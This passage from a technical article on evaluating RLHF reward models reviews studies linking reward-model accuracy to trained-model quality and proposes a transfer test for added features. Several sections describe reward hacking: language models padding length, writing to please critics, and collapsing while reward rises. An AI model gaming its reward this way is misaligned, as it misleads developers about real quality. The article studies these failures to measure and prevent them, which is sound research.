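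Errors can even be useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers an excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. If the language model writes the excellent response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average is −0.44. By the formula above, the push towards the mediocre response is then 26 times as strong as the push towards the excellent one, so the language model can get stuck writing the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response as bad would avoid this and could train the language model faster than one that scored every response correctly.

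### What happened when researchers trained language models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the best test with human judges. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine leading reward models scored them. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with a random response as the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which.

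The best copy was rated 1216 and the original Llama 1178, so the copy should win about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original. Accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes from the same site predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, so the highest correlation is probably an overestimate. The effects on ratings were also small. The larger of two reward models from one family was two points more accurate than the smaller (66.6% against 64.6%), and its copy of Llama had a rating seven points higher, about one standard error. An experiment of this size could easily miss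 the effect of a two-point gain from an added feature.

DPO is also a mild test, because the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses once, much as it does in best-of-N sampling. Reward model accuracy is usually less closely linked to improvement when a language model trains against the scores directly. Malik and colleagues trained a language model this way with 17 reward models. Its average on nine tests rose from 54.1 to about 60 with every reasonable reward model, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results were much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

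Shang and colleagues also tried a more forgiving measure. It counts a pair as correct if

$$r(y_r) < \max\{r(y_c),\, \bar r\},$$

so a wrong ranking does no harm to the total when the rejected response scores below the language model's average and training would discourage it anyway. This usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but not well.

Older results are similar. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained language model, and *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) got its best language models from moderately accurate reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) disagrees most clearly. It trained a language model with GRPO against 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%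 of the variation in the results, but scores on a benchmark of cultural knowledge, matched to the tasks, explained more than 60%. Accuracy can evidently predict the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test pairs resemble the intended use.

Two reward models can also reach the same accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The models' accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A language model trained against the first improved steadily, but when trained against the second, its performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the reasoning behind the second reward model's correct choices failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for the first.

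Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained language models at 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasoning also matched a reference explanation raised the correlation to 0.92 to 0.96. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the study covers only a few reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. The same check would suit a reward model with rubrics or critiques as added features, where accuracy might rise because the model chooses the right response for a poor reason, such as its bullet points.

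### When the language model can change the feature

During reinforcement learning, a language model can exploit any feature that depends on its response. For example, it can raise the predicted reading time by writing longer responses, or write in a way that draws praise from an LLM critic. It can't change who the annotator is or a reference answer written beforehand, and it can affect mouse movements only if people read the new responses.

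A reward model that uses length can rank every test pair correctly and still mislead reinforcement learning. Suppose the value people see in a response of $\ell$ hundred words is $0.6\ell - 0.1\ell^2$, which rises until 300 words and then falls. All the training and test pairs contain responses of 100 to 200 words. In that range longer is always better, by an average of 0.3 per hundred words, so a reward model that adds 0.3 per hundred words ranks the pairs perfectly. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write 600-word responses. These score 1.5 points higher than 100-word responses, but their value to people is zero instead of 0.5. The test pairs could not reveal this error because none contained a response that long.

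*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation as a pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising throughout training, while quality as people see it improves for a while and then often declines.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary reward model's effect comes from response length. They trained language models against learned reward models, then repeated the training with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. LLM judges, built to imitate human annotators, compared the trained models' responses with the original model's.

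| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for picking the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, training on length produced shorter answers than picking the longest of eight responses (an average of 118 tokens versus 141), but had a higher win rate (56% versus 48%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the original language model, a standard part of the training, ruled out padding and led to more descriptive answers.

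They also calculated how much of the rise in reward remained among responses of similar length. They sorted responses into bins of 20 tokens, took the change in average reward within each bin, and averaged over bins:

$$\text{gain not due to length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar R_b^{\text{after}} - \bar R_b^{\text{before}}\right),$$

where $n_b$ is the number of responses in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. On WebGPT this was 0.02 of a total rise of 0.82. The two sets of responses hardly overlapped in length there, so the estimate is rough, and a run with a stronger penalty for straying put the share at 15%. The shares were 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD.

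Developers of a gaze feature could use this design by training one language model against the reward model with gaze, one against the text-only baseline, and one against length alone. If the first and third do equally well, the gaze feature has contributed nothing beyond what length provides.

Language models can exploit a reward for length even when it is deliberate. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) gave longer solutions a higher reward to encourage more thorough reasoning, and found that models exploited this reward. *ODIN* (2024) uses length only while training the reward model. It trains two outputs, one to follow length and one to be independent of it, and discards the length output before reinforcement learning.

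### Reporting length next to win rates

Better reward models have not removed the problem. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two language models against the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads the RewardBench 2 table. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that multiplies the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

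where $\ell$ is the length of the response, $\bar\ell$ is the average length for the same prompt and $\alpha$ is 0.33. Multiplying means that a short but useless response still earns little, whereas a penalty subtracted from the reward can make brevity pay on its own.

| Language model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
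| | Ordinary | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | Length-scaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | Ordinary | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | Length-scaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

After ordinary training, the 4B model looks far better than before on Arena-Hard and worse on AlpacaEval. Both use an LLM judge, but one version of AlpacaEval corrects for length, which may explain the disagreement. The ordinary runs leave open whether the model learned anything useful from the reward model, but the length-scaled runs show that it did and that the doubled length was unnecessary. The Arena-Hard scores alone would not have shown this.

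Reward models can also differ in how much they encourage longer responses. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised that model's scores largely by making responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable and gave better Arena-Hard results after a correction for style.

Every win rate should at least be reported with the average answer length. Training at several settings and plotting win rate against length, as *ODIN* does, is more informative, because at a single setting one reward model may win only because it leads to longer answers. If the version with the added feature has a higher win rate at every length, length cannot explain its advantage.

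### A transfer test for an added feature

The following test starts with the step that takes the least work, because a failure there can make the later steps unnecessary. Both reward models stay fixed after their original training.

1. **New prompts and people.** The developers take prompts from a source that neither reward model trained on. The language model they intend to train writes 16 responses to each, and annotators who did not label the original data compare random pairs of them. The accuracy gain on these pairs is the best estimate of what the feature adds in use. The developers should also report the variance of each reward model's scores, after putting both on the same scale.
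2. **Best-of-16 sampling.** Each reward model picks its favourite response. Where the picks differ, people compare them without knowing which is which. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% probability takes about 780 such comparisons.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The developers train the language model against each reward model, with several seeds and equal tuning. They compare the results at several points in training, since a reward model that is ahead early may be behind after overoptimisation sets in. The reward models and the language model should share a lineage, or a mismatch may hide the feature's effect.

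The judge in the last two steps must not share the feature's bias. If GPT-4o wrote the critiques, GPT-4o should not judge the outcome. If the feature is reading time, a judge that favours long answers will make the feature look useful even if it isn't. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used ArmoRM as the judge, which is reasonable for comparing reward models in general, and both teams repeated their main experiments with another judge. But a reward model trained on ordinary preference data is a poor judge of whether an added feature helps, because it may have learned the same artifacts. Human judges are better, but they also need to compare responses of matched length. If the feature is annotator identity, the only suitable judge is the user whose preferences the model is meant to predict.

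Recording people as they read new responses is feasible for a few hundred pairs, but expensive for best-of-16 sampling and unworkable for reinforcement learning. Developers can instead use the recorded feature to label existing pairs and train on those, as in the IFLLM study.

### Gains that are useful without transferring

Some uses never require the reward model to score new responses. A company may have millions of logged conversations with mouse recordings and almost no ratings, and want to know which of two assistants its users preferred. If each inferred label is correct with probability $p$, and the errors favour neither assistant, the number of labels needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to

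$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

Raising accuracy from 55% to 64%, as reported for IFLLM, would cut the number needed by a factor of almost eight. The same labels could help the company find conversations worth a human review. For these purposes, it doesn't matter that the feature is unavailable for a response nobody has read.

The gain must hold for the users and the interface in the logs. A model trained on data from paid workers who had to rate every answer may fail on users who never rate anything. The company should therefore first collect real ratings for a random sample of its own conversations. It should also check the model's errors separately for each assistant. If one assistant writes longer answers and users leave their mouse over long answers for longer, the inferred labels will favour that assistant, and adding more conversations will make the wrong result look more certain.

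If the company then trains a text-only reward model on these labels for reinforcement learning, the language model can exploit any bias in them. A preference for longer responses that was harmless in a report about past conversations would now reward the language model for writing more, so this use needs the full transfer test.
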